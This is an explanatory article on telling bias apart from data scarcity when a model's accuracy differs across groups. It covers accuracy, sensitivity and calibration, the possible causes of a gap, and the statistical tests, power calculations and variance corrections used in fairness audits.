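# Telling bias apart from data scarcity when a model's accuracy differs across groups

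## What an accuracy gap between groups can mean

Predictive models are often more accurate for one group of people than for another. Software that reads X-rays may make more mistakes on older patients than on younger ones, and a program that forecasts exam results may do worse on pupils who have recently changed schools. An accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in the share of cases a model gets right, though the term also covers gaps in other performance measures if the measure is named. Evaluators find these gaps through disaggregated evaluation, which means calculating the measure separately for each group. A single overall figure can hide very large gaps. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that is right 90% of the time overall but gets every case in one group right and every case in another wrong.

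People often explain an accuracy gap by saying that the model is biased against a group or that there was not enough data on it. Either may be true, but each explanation covers several problems that need different remedies. More training data will not help much if the group's recorded outcomes are wrong, and adjusting the scores is premature if the evaluator has tested only a few people from the group.

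Outsiders often have to work out whether a gap reflects bias or data scarcity, although only developers can say with authority where the training data came from. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model, along with 248 later sources. They found that developers reported little on social impacts and that their reporting on bias was declining, while outside evaluators covered performance gaps more thoroughly.

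### Accuracy and the measures behind it

Imagine a model that predicts who will complete a course. It gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and it flags as a likely completer anyone whose score passes a threshold. An evaluator later compares the predictions with what happened, for 10,000 people in group A and 400 in group B. The model was right about 90% of group A and 85% of group B. (Over all 10,400 people its accuracy is 89.8%, so the pooled figure gives no hint of a problem.)

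To see where the five points went, one needs three more quantities. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, here the share who complete the course. Sensitivity is the share of true completers that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-completers that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with the base rate supplying the weights:

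accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

In group A, the base rate is 20%, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 95%, so accuracy is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.90.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves. A model has calibration within groups if, in every group, people with the same score have the outcome at the rate the score states. Of the people in group B with a score of 0.3, 30% should go on to complete the course, and likewise in group A. As a formula:

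P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Here Y = 1 means that the person completes the course, R is the score and G is the group. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) point out in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that calibration, unlike sensitivity and specificity, does not depend on where one puts the threshold. Calibration is also a weak requirement. If 20% of group A complete the course, a model that gave everyone in the group a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for predicting which of them will complete it.

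### Three ways to reach 85%

Different situations can produce the same accuracy in group B. In each of the three cases below, the model is right about 340 of the 400 people.

| | Base rate | Completers flagged (sensitivity) | Non-completers left unflagged (specificity) | Right in all | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 7,600 of 8,000 (95%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 1,800 (18%) |
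| Group B, case 1: more completers | 40% | 112 of 160 (70%) | 228 of 240 (95%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 124 (31%) |
| Group B, case 2: scarce in training | 20% | 44 of 80 (55%) | 296 of 320 (92.5%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 68 (17%) |
| Group B, case 3: scores too low | 20% | 21 of 80 (26%) | 319 of 320 (99.7%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 22 (5.5%) |

In case 1 the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Its accuracy is lower in group B because that group has more completers, whom the model is worse at recognising. Specificity exceeds sensitivity by 25 points, so each extra point of base rate lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, and group B's 20 extra points account for the whole five-point gap. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, give the same warning about a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest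 X-rays, where specificity is also typically higher than sensitivity. Accuracy is also a poor guide to usefulness here. The crude rule "nobody will complete" would be right for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so the model beats it by 10 points in A and by 25 in B.

In case 2 the base rates match, but the model is worse at telling completers from non-completers in group B because its training data included few people like them, so both rates drop.

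In case 3, specificity is almost perfect but sensitivity has dropped sharply, and the model flags only 22 people when 80 will complete. It can still rank the people in group B, but it scores them all too low, so few pass the threshold. We can check this by assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for completers and one for non-completers. Sensitivity and specificity then determine the distance between the curves, which is 2.2 standard deviations in group A, 2.1 in case 3 and only 1.6 in case 2. So in case 3 the model separates completers from non-completers almost as well as it does in group A, but its scores for group B are about 1.1 standard deviations too low.

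These patterns are clues, not proof, because different causes can produce the same pattern. The X-ray model, for example, had an accuracy of 91% for patients up to 60 and 84% for those over 60, with both lower sensitivity (45% against 51%) and lower specificity (92% against 95%) for the older patients. This is the pattern of case 2, which suggests scarcity, but older patients were presumably not scarce in the training data, since it came from the same dataset as the test images, 55% of which were from over-60s. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, mention two more likely causes. Older patients more often have other illnesses, which makes prediction harder, and in standard chest X-ray datasets the oldest patients have the most label errors.

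Real gaps often mix these cases, as the comparison by race in the same X-ray data shows. Accuracy was 83% for Black patients and 87% for White patients. Sensitivity was higher for Black patients (60% against 43%), but specificity was lower (89% against 94%). The model caught more of the true cases among Black patients and raised more false alarms, as if its scores for them were too high, which is the reverse of case 3. The base rates also seem to differ. Putting the rounded figures into the accuracy formula implies that roughly 14% of the White patients and 20% of the Black patients had the condition.

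### Where a gap can come from

The measured gap may not be real. When a test set has few cases from a group, a problem called test-set scarcity, the group's measured accuracy is only a rough estimate. This can happen even in a large test set. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a diabetes test set of 5,000 patients, of whom 620 were women over 80 and six were Hispanic women over 80. With six patients, one more mistake lowers the measured accuracy by 17 points. A sample this small can just as easily hide a real gap.

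Training-set scarcity is a different problem. The model had too few cases from the group to learn it well, so its true performance there is worse. People call both problems "not enough data", and the two often occur together, because a group that is rare in the population tends to be rare in both datasets. But if the evaluator tests the course model on another 10,000 people from group B, the uncertainty about the gap almost disappears while the model itself does not improve. If the developer instead adds thousands of people from group B to the training set and the evaluator tests the new model on the same 400, the model may well improve, but the evaluator may have trouble detecting the improvement.

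A model is not always less accurate on a group that is rare in its training data. If the same pattern links inputs to outcomes in both groups, the model learns what it needs for the minority from the majority's cases. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports no consistent correlation between a group's share of the original training data and how much performance on that group shifted when its share of later training data changed.

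Petersen and colleagues put this on a more exact footing, adapting a framework from *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). Imagine training the model many times over, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For a given person, the expected squared error is then

(average prediction − best possible prediction)² + variance of the predictions + irreducible error

and averaging over a group's members gives the figure for the group. Say that someone's true chance of completing the course, given everything the model can know, is 0.6. The models predict 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared difference is 0.01, the variance is 0.01, and the irreducible error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the person will either finish or not and nobody can tell which. Training-set scarcity raises the variance, since the prediction comes to depend on which few cases happened to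 be in the sample. It can also pull the average prediction away from the best one, when training favours the majority's pattern. A model too simple for the data has that problem however large the sample.

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs, so neither more data nor a better model reduces it. Suppose the inputs divide group A into people with a 10% chance of completing and people with a 90% chance, but divide group B only into people with 30% and 70% chances. The best achievable accuracy is 90% in A and 70% in B, and a model that predicts those chances exactly is calibrated in both. Something similar happens with chest X-rays, and better inputs would help there. Breast tissue can obscure the image, which may be why models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases in a study by Larrazabal and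 colleagues, discussed by Petersen and colleagues.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even an ideal model would usually perform unequally across groups. They considered groups that differ in their inputs, in their base rates, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, and found that the best possible prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of these cases. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor default expectation for an evaluator to hold.

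An accuracy gap can also come from differences in case mix, meaning the characteristics of a group that make its cases easier or harder to predict. These differences can lead people to misidentify the group the model fails. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a model that performs poorly on elderly people. If a larger share of the women than of the men are elderly, a comparison by sex will make the model appear to fail women.

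A score can also work differently for one group, as in case 3. The course model might rely on how often people log in to the course website. If people in group B mostly download the material and study offline, a low login count is weak evidence of low effort, and the model will underrate them.

The last possible cause is faulty labels. Label bias means that labelling errors differ between groups, as when doctors miss a disease more often in women. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive training cases as negative. Performance on that group fell significantly only where a model could easily tell from the images which group a case belonged to. Otherwise, the other group's correct labels mostly compensated for the errors. Errors in the test labels distort the measured accuracy. If 5% of group B's test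 labels are wrong at random, a flawless model will appear only 95% accurate on that group. If the test labels repeat the systematic errors of the training labels, the test cannot reveal them.

### What people mean by bias

Almost none of these causes are what journalists mean by a biased algorithm, yet several are called bias. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) offers a taxonomy of the word's meanings, and Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, call the word "semantically overloaded". A few of its meanings matter for interpreting an accuracy gap.

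Estimator bias, in statistics, means that a statistic is too high or too low on average, which can happen without anyone being treated unfairly. If the course model were 90% accurate in both groups, the measured gap, ignoring its sign, would still average about 1.2 points with these sample sizes, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. In the error formula above, the difference between the average prediction and the best possible one is a bias in this sense.

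Machine learning researchers also use the term inductive bias for the assumptions a method makes about what kind of pattern to look for. Some of these assumptions are unavoidable, and they do harm when they are wrong. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) uses the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow y = x². If the points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line is horizontal at y = 1/3. Even with a million points, the line stays there, and it is off by 1/3 at the centre and 2/3 at the ends.

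Differential prediction, or predictive bias, means that the same score goes with different average outcomes in different groups. Case 3 is an example if the model is calibrated for group A, because people in group B with a score of 0.3 complete the course more than 30% of the time. Measurement bias means that people who are alike in the trait being measured tend to get different scores because of their group. For example, an arithmetic test with long-winded questions can give children who are still learning the language lower scores than other children who are equally good at arithmetic. A difference in average scores does not establish measurement bias. Booth and colleagues note that a measure of height is not biased just because men come out taller than women.

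Finally, unfairness is a judgement about values. Booth and colleagues stress that people may find an unbiased measure unfair, and may also disagree about whether a biased measure is unfair. Elsewhere, they write less carefully that face recognition software would be biased if its accuracy varied by race or gender, which makes every accuracy gap a bias by definition. That definition is hard to reconcile with the results of Pfohl and colleagues, because the best possible model would then usually count as biased, as would the course model in case 1. It seems better to use "accuracy gap" for the observation and to say which kind of bias one suspects.

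### How two fields came to the problem

Researchers in psychological and educational testing faced this question first. Hutchinson and Mitchell's history recounts that tests for jobs and college places came under scrutiny immediately after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by institutions with federal funding. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for the group's members. She examined the SAT, the American college admissions test, at three colleges with Black and White students. At two she found no significant difference between the groups, and at the third the test predicted better grades for Black students than they went on to get. In the same year, Cleary and Hilton (1966), in *An Investigation of Item Bias PSAT*, used "bias" to mean an interaction between test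 question and group, so that some questions are harder for one group than its results on the other questions would suggest. Researchers went on proposing rival definitions of fair selection until March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to them, and after that the search for such definitions seems to have stopped. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of them in 1973, wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had not produced an analysis that could settle whether a test was fair. The work on single questions was more successful, and test designers still use its methods.

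The problem reached machine learning in the 2010s, and both common explanations, scarce data and biased data, appeared from the start. Moritz Hardt argued in *How big data is unfair* (2014) that there is always proportionately less data about minorities, so models of them tend to be worse, at least where patterns learned from the general population don't hold for them. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) emphasized data that pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers. Large audits followed. The Gender Shades study found that three commercial programs for classifying gender from faces made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST compared how face recognition systems performed by race, sex, age and country of birth. Much of the mathematics was already old. Hutchinson and Mitchell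 show that "equality of opportunity", a fairness criterion Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, is identical to Cole's 1973 definition. However, they knew of no machine learning counterpart to the testing field's methods for finding questions that work differently across groups.

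## Testing whether a gap between two groups exceeds chance

Before explaining an accuracy gap, the evaluator should check whether chance alone could have produced it. The course model was correct for 90% of the 10,000 people tested in group A and 85% of the 400 tested in group B. A different 400 people from group B might have given 83% or 88%, so the evaluator needs to know how much the gap could vary by chance.

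### The standard error of a gap

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over many imaginary repetitions of the test, each on a fresh sample of people. For the difference between two proportions it is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

where p is the share of a group the model gets right and n is the number of people tested. For the course model this gives √(0.90 × 0.10/10,000 + 0.85 × 0.15/400) = √(0.000009 + 0.000319) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, here from 1.5 to 8.5 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of repetitions.

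If the evaluator had tested only 100 people from group B and again found 85% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the interval would run from −2 to 12. The model might then be much worse for group B, or slightly better.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 400 people in group B, group A accounts for less than 3% of the variance, so testing another 10,000 people from group A would hardly narrow the interval. The evaluator needs about four times as many people from group B to halve the interval's width.

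The formula assumes that the people tested are a random sample of those the model will be used on, and that their results are independent of one another. It accounts for random variation in who is sampled but not for wrong labels. It also can't identify the cause of a gap. In case 1, for example, the five-point gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, even though the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups.

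### Choosing a test

The usual test for two proportions is the z-test. It assumes that the two true accuracies are equal and estimates the shared accuracy by pooling both groups, which gives 9,340 right out of 10,400, or 89.8%. Using that figure for both groups, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap is 3.2 standard errors from zero. If the true accuracies were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in a thousand tests. Evaluators conventionally call a gap significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. The same gap with 100 people in group B would have a p-value of 10%.

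The z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which needs a fair number of both right and wrong answers in each group. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* gives an example where one group has too few. Its model predicts whether a patient will respond to the drug infliximab. It was right about all four of the validation patients aged 40 or over and about 57 of the 71 aged 16 to 40 (80%). The paper sensibly draws no conclusion about fairness from this, but the formula above would make the 20-point gap look significant. Since p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1, the four patients add nothing to the standard error, and the interval for the gap runs from 10 to 29 points.

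Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting possibilities. It takes the totals as given, here 61 right answers and 14 wrong ones among 75 patients, and calculates how often four patients picked at random would all be among the 61, which is 43% of the time. No other number of right answers among four patients is more likely, so the two-sided p-value is 1.

A permutation test randomly reassigns the group labels thousands of times, recalculates the gap each time, and measures how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. For a gap in accuracy, the result agrees closely with Fisher's test. The permutation test is more useful for measures with no simple standard error, but shuffling removes every difference between the groups, including differences that the evaluator isn't testing. In case 1, for example, group B has 160 completers. If we compare sensitivities by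 shuffling the labels of all 10,400 people, the new "group B" will contain only about 83 completers, because its base rate falls to the overall 21%. The shuffled gaps then have a standard deviation of 5.1 points instead of the correct 3.8, so the test will miss gaps it should find.

One remedy is to shuffle group labels only among people with the same outcome, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) do in *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models that they tried out on synthetic patients. Another, from *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), is to divide each gap, real or shuffled, by its own estimated standard error before comparing the real gap with the shuffled ones.

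In the simulations in *FairTree* (2026), a permutation test had almost no chance of detecting moderate differences between two groups in average loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is. A fluctuation test, which looks for systematic drift in the model's errors across values of an attribute, detected them much more often, and it kept its advantage when the smaller group made up only 20% of 500 cases. The permutation test's low power is presumably specific to the procedure used, since permutation tests have about the same power as the z-test for a plain difference between two proportions in large samples.

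The bootstrap produces an interval for almost any measure. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from each group, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the gap. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. In tiny groups, however, the bootstrap fails in the same way as the formula. If a group has only four people and the model is right about all of them, every new sample will also contain four right answers.

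In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use US census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They compare how often the model predicts an income above that level in each group. One group had only two members in the test set, yet both the standard formula and the bootstrap put its gap from everyone else between −20.4 and −19.2 points, a range far too narrow for a sample of two people.

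Their solution is a Bayesian method for small groups. It starts by treating every possible split between favourable and unfavourable predictions as equally plausible, then updates this with the observed counts. It then draws many plausible pairs of rates, calculates the gap for each pair, and keeps the middle 95% of those gaps. For the group of two, the interval runs from −19 to 49 points. The starting assumption matters a great deal with so few people. When Ferrara and colleagues built a strong assumption from the training data, the interval ran from −19.5 to 0.

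They combine the two methods in one rule, which uses the z-test if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions both in the group and among everyone else, and the Bayesian method otherwise. On the census data, lowering the cut-off from 30 to 1 raised the number of gaps flagged from 1,097 to 1,159, counted over all groups and 20 random splits of the data. Varying the cut-off between 20 and 1,000 made almost no difference. If applied to right and wrong answers instead, the rule would use the Bayesian method for the course model's 100-person test, because the model made only 15 errors in group B.

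### Repeated records from one person

All of these methods go wrong if the evaluator treats several records from one person as if they came from different people. Suppose the 400 results in group B come from 100 people who each took four courses. If the model is always right about some people and always wrong about others, the three extra records per person add no information. The correct interval is the one for 100 people, from −2 to 12 points.

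Usually the records overlap only partly. If each person has m records, and the results within a person have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four records and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 400 records carry as much information as 160 independent ones. The interval for the gap becomes −0.6 to 10.6 points, which includes zero, so the gap is no longer significant.

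The remedy is to resample people rather than records. Each time the bootstrap draws a person, it includes all of that person's records, and a permutation test likewise moves a person's records together. When Zhang and Chu (2026) audited models that predict hospital readmission in *Same Model, Different People*, they had planned to resample hospital stays but switched to resampling patients because the 19,938 stays in their test set came from only 13,998 patients.

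### What the test could have detected

A test that finds no gap is informative only if it would probably have found one if one existed. A test's power is the probability that it finds a true gap of a given size. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

It follows from the standard error in two steps. For significance at the 5% level, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap varies around the true one, and a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap must therefore lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

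minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

With 400 people in group B, this is 5.1 points. With 100, it is 10 points, and the chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points is 29%. Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. In the 100-person test, a measured gap must reach 7 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 5 points, any significant result that correctly favours group A overstates it by at least 2 points.

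The evaluator can calculate power before the test, since this requires only the number of people in each group and rough estimates of the accuracies. Calculating power afterwards from the measured gap is pointless, because the result merely restates the p-value.

Sensitivity and specificity are harder to compare than accuracy because each uses only part of the group. In case 1, the model flagged exactly 70% of completers in both groups. But group B has only 160 completers, so the standard error is

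√(0.70 × 0.30/2,000 + 0.70 × 0.30/160) = 0.038

The interval extends about 7 points on either side of zero, and the minimum detectable gap is about 10.5 points. The equal sensitivities in case 1 are therefore weaker evidence of a pure base-rate effect than they seemed. A model that truly flagged 64% of group B's completers could easily have produced the same table.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in sensitivity, the evaluator would need about 980 completers from group B. With 40% of the group completing the course, that requires a sample of nearly 2,500 people. If only 20% completed it, the sample would have to be nearly 5,000.

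### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A non-significant gap does not establish that a model is fair, because the test may have included too few people to detect a real difference. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) nevertheless presents a procedure that certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. If this rule were applied to accuracy, the course model would pass after a test on 100 people from group B and fail after a test on 400, even with the same measured gap. The rule would therefore give a developer who wanted the certificate a reason to test as few people as possible. Researchers studying personnel tests have similarly misread non-significant results from studies with low power.

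The trouble lies in where the burden of proof falls. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out, a conventional significance test takes zero disparity as its starting hypothesis, so a model passes unless there is enough evidence against it. An equivalence test reverses this. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest gap that would be tolerable, and then tests these hypotheses, in the form that *Suitability Filter* (2025) gives for comparing a classifier's performance on two datasets:

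H₀: |true gap| > m
H₁: |true gap| ≤ m

The model passes only if the evaluator can reject H₀. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above m and the other to rule out a gap below −m. With a 5% error rate for each, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and m.

The table applies a five-point margin to the course model, and adds an imaginary comparison between two large groups. All figures are percentage points.

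| Comparison | Measured gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, case 1 (240 non-completers in B) | 0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | −2.3 to 2.3 | Equal to within 5 points |
| Sensitivity, case 1 (160 completers in B) | 0 | −7.4 to 7.4 | −6.2 to 6.2 | Undecided |
| Accuracy, 400 people in B | 5 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 2.0 to 8.0 | A real gap, possibly above 5 points |
| Accuracy, 100 people in B | 5 | −2.0 to 12.0 | −0.9 to 10.9 | Undecided |
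| Accuracy of 90% and 89%, 10,000 people in each group | 1 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A real gap, but below 5 points |

The measured gaps in specificity and sensitivity are both zero, but only specificity passes the equivalence test. With 160 completers, the sensitivity comparison had almost no chance of passing, however well the model performed, because its 90% interval is wider than the margins. For an 80% chance of passing when the true sensitivities are equal, the evaluator would need about 1,120 completers from group B, or 2,800 people. The last row shows the opposite case, where a trivial gap is statistically significant because the test is large. Developers have a reason to collect larger samples, because they make it easier for a model with a small enough gap to pass an equivalence test.

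Evaluators have to fix the margin before they see the interval. The sensitivities in case 1 would pass with a margin of seven points, so an evaluator who chose the margin afterward could get either verdict. The right margin depends on how much harm a gap does, so it can't be determined by statistics. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* takes its margins from tolerances in existing regulatory guidance. Few evaluators seem to go through these steps. According to *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which covers machine learning in healthcare, investigators often report subgroup results without checking whether their samples are large enough to tell bias from noise or to show that performance is comparable.

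An evaluator who doesn't want to choose where the burden of proof falls can report two figures. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes reporting the highest performance that the data do not rule out and the highest that they establish. For group B on its own, a test of 400 people gives 88% and 82%. A test of only 100 people raises the first figure to 91% and lowers the second to 79%.

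### How small is too small

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated where this "no-power" zone begins. If a model gives 90% of the population an unfavourable prediction, they find that a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before an evaluator can establish that it is at a disadvantage. A simple calculation gives the same threshold. If each person has a 90% chance of an unfavourable prediction, the probability that all 35 get one is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, the usual limit for one side of a two-sided test.

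The smallest sample that can show a gap depends on the gap's direction. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in a very large reference group. Two people from another group could in principle be enough to show that the model does worse there, because if its accuracy were the same, it would get both wrong only 1% of the time. Showing that it does better would take 35 right answers in a row.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this boundary as the minimal detectable disparity, but it is much smaller than the minimum detectable gap. It is the smallest measured gap that would count as significant, and the test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. In the 35-person example, if the group's true rate of unfavourable predictions were 97%, all 35 members would get one in only 34% of samples.

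*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how often a statistical test on a trained model's predictions would detect a known gap. In its artificial data, the best decision rule had a sensitivity of 85% in a large reference group and 70% in small groups. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of cases when a small group had around 5 positives (people who truly have the outcome), 52% with 30, and 95% with 120. The formulas above predict 11%, 43% and 95%, which is close considering that the experiment had only ten runs and used a somewhat different test. The formulas also imply that an 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 73 positives.

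These numbers are counts of positives rather than of everyone in the group. Half the people in the artificial data had the outcome, so 5 positives meant about 10 people. In a group with a base rate of 10%, 73 positives would mean 730 people. With 5 positives, the test flagged 9% of the groups with a 15-point gap and about 7% of the groups with no gap, so a significant result was hardly more likely with the gap than without it.

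The paper recommends treating such groups as unresolved and reporting their sizes, intervals and minimum detectable gaps. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, it suggests looking at other kinds of evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions. (Testing many small groups brings the further problem that some will differ significantly by chance alone.)

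Audits routinely contain groups this small. Roy and colleagues divided their synthetic patients by 15 characteristics, such as age and income, and by three combinations of these. Half of the groups had 308 test patients or fewer, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. If 30% of a group of 308 have the disease, it has about 92 positives, and the minimum detectable gap in sensitivity between two such groups is about 19 points.

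Roy and colleagues found that the largest gap between age groups in sensitivity or false alarm rate averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases they simulated. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. They rightly decline to conclude that the model treats age groups equally.

But their minimum detectable gaps are somewhat too high. The gap between patients with and without disabilities was significant for all 16 diseases, even though it averaged 9.5 points and the supposed minimum was 17. One reason may be that their formula assumes both groups are the size of the smaller one. It also counts only positives, although a gap in false alarms depends on the negatives, which are more numerous. Correcting the formula would not change the conclusion for age, because the minimum detectable gap in sensitivity would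 be about 23 points even with a very large comparison group.

A separate power table in the same paper needs recalculating before anyone uses it. For 500 people per group, it lists a minimum detectable gap of 6.5 points, which should mean an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, but only a 9% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. For 8,000 people per group, the figures are 1.6 points and 73%, although a test should almost never miss a gap three times the minimum. The chances of detection fit the paper's formula if about 14% of the people are positives. The minimum gaps don't seem to fit, because the formula gives 8.1 points for 500 positives per group. Recalculating shows that an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires about 1,320 positives per group, or about 9,400 people per group if 14% are positives.

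### Verdicts near the threshold

Many audits pass or fail a model depending on whether the measured gap is below some threshold. When the interval contains the threshold, a different sample could easily have reversed the verdict. Other small changes can reverse it too. Zhang and Chu kept the model, the test cases and the audit rules fixed and varied only how the computer handled numbers. Companies often run models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and the rounding slightly shifts the scores, so people whose scores are close to the cut-off may get a different decision.

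Researchers examined 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, with a threshold of 5 points, on a small language model and two simpler kinds of model. The interval contained the threshold for 17 of them. Switching to a lower-precision setup changed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. On a larger language model, for which the researchers had fixed the comparison in advance, the switch changed 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the threshold and none of the other 15.

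Both verdicts that changed on the larger model compared men with women in predictions of who is employed. One was based on the gap in the share predicted to be employed. With 32-bit arithmetic, the gap was 5.7 points (interval 4.3 to 7.0) and the model failed. With an 8-bit setup, the gap was 4.2 points and it passed. But the 8-bit model also predicted employment for 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select as many people as the 32-bit model had, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed again, so the 8-bit model was not clearly fairer.

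Zhang and Chu thought of the 6-of-17 comparison only after seeing the data. The 17 verdicts with gaps nearest to 5 points also included all six changes, so closeness to the threshold predicts the changes equally well. The pattern also had exceptions. When they tried a different cut-off for the small language model's employment predictions, the 8-bit setup reversed a verdict whose interval, from 6.5 to 8.1 points, was well above the 5-point threshold. In another case, lower precision overturned an equivalence verdict whose interval had been inside the margin. A verdict is much less likely to change with a new sample if its interval excludes the threshold, but the evaluator should still test the model in the form people will use.

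## Comparing many groups, most of them small

Audits often cover far more than two groups. Five racial groups, eight age bands and two sexes make 80 combinations, and most of these will have few people in the test set. An evaluator can still calculate an interval for any one gap. But people focus on the gap between the best and worst groups, and chance alone can make that gap very large.

Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in each of 100 groups, and the evaluator tests 50 people from each. The sampling variance of one group's measured accuracy is 0.80 × 0.20/50 = 0.0032, so the standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points. Most groups will score between 74% and 86%. But on average the highest score will be 93% and the lowest 65%, a 28-point gap due entirely to chance. With only two groups of 50, the average gap would be about 6 points. Adding a group never narrows the range of scores,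 so the model tends to look worse as the evaluator tests more groups.

### Separating real variation from noise

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the difference between the best and worst groups, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. All six came out too high in their simulations, and several are built into auditing software.

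The error also distorts comparisons between attributes. Suppose 5,000 people divide evenly into either 15 age groups or 40 languages, and the model is 80% accurate for everyone. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across age groups and 3.6 points across languages, so the evaluator may conclude that language matters more.

For the variance, the size of the error has a simple formula. Each measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus an independent sampling error, so the variances add:

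expected variance of measured accuracies = variance of true accuracies + average sampling variance

The correction is to subtract the noise:

estimated true variance = variance of measured accuracies − average of p(1 − p)/n

If the result is negative, the evaluator sets it to zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many studies have long used it. In the example with 100 groups, a measured variance of 0.0057 (a standard deviation of 7.5 points) would leave 0.0025 after the correction, or a standard deviation of about 5 points in the true accuracies, while a measured variance of 0.0032 would leave zero.

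The correction matters most when the true differences are small. In one of Lum and colleagues' simulations, where the true accuracies ran from 10% to 90%, their variance was 0.055 and sampling noise added only about 0.004. The correction is slightly too small, because p(1 − p)/n underestimates the sampling variance on average. The shortfall is 2% for groups of 50 and 10% for groups of 10, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes it.

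### Why an ordinary bootstrap repeats the error

The obvious way to get an interval for the true variance is to bootstrap the corrected estimate, but this fails badly. The measured accuracies already contain one round of sampling noise, and drawing new samples from each group's 50 results adds another. The sampling variance of a bootstrapped accuracy is

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

which is 0.0063 in the example, almost twice the original 0.0032. A single correction removes only about half of it. A typical bootstrap sample will then suggest that the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, even though they are identical. Lum and colleagues therefore apply a double correction, which subtracts the whole of this larger amount from the variance in each bootstrap sample.

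They simulated 1,000 audits of 100 groups, with about 5,000 people in each audit, and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, all 80% accurate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 90 people, all 80% accurate | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
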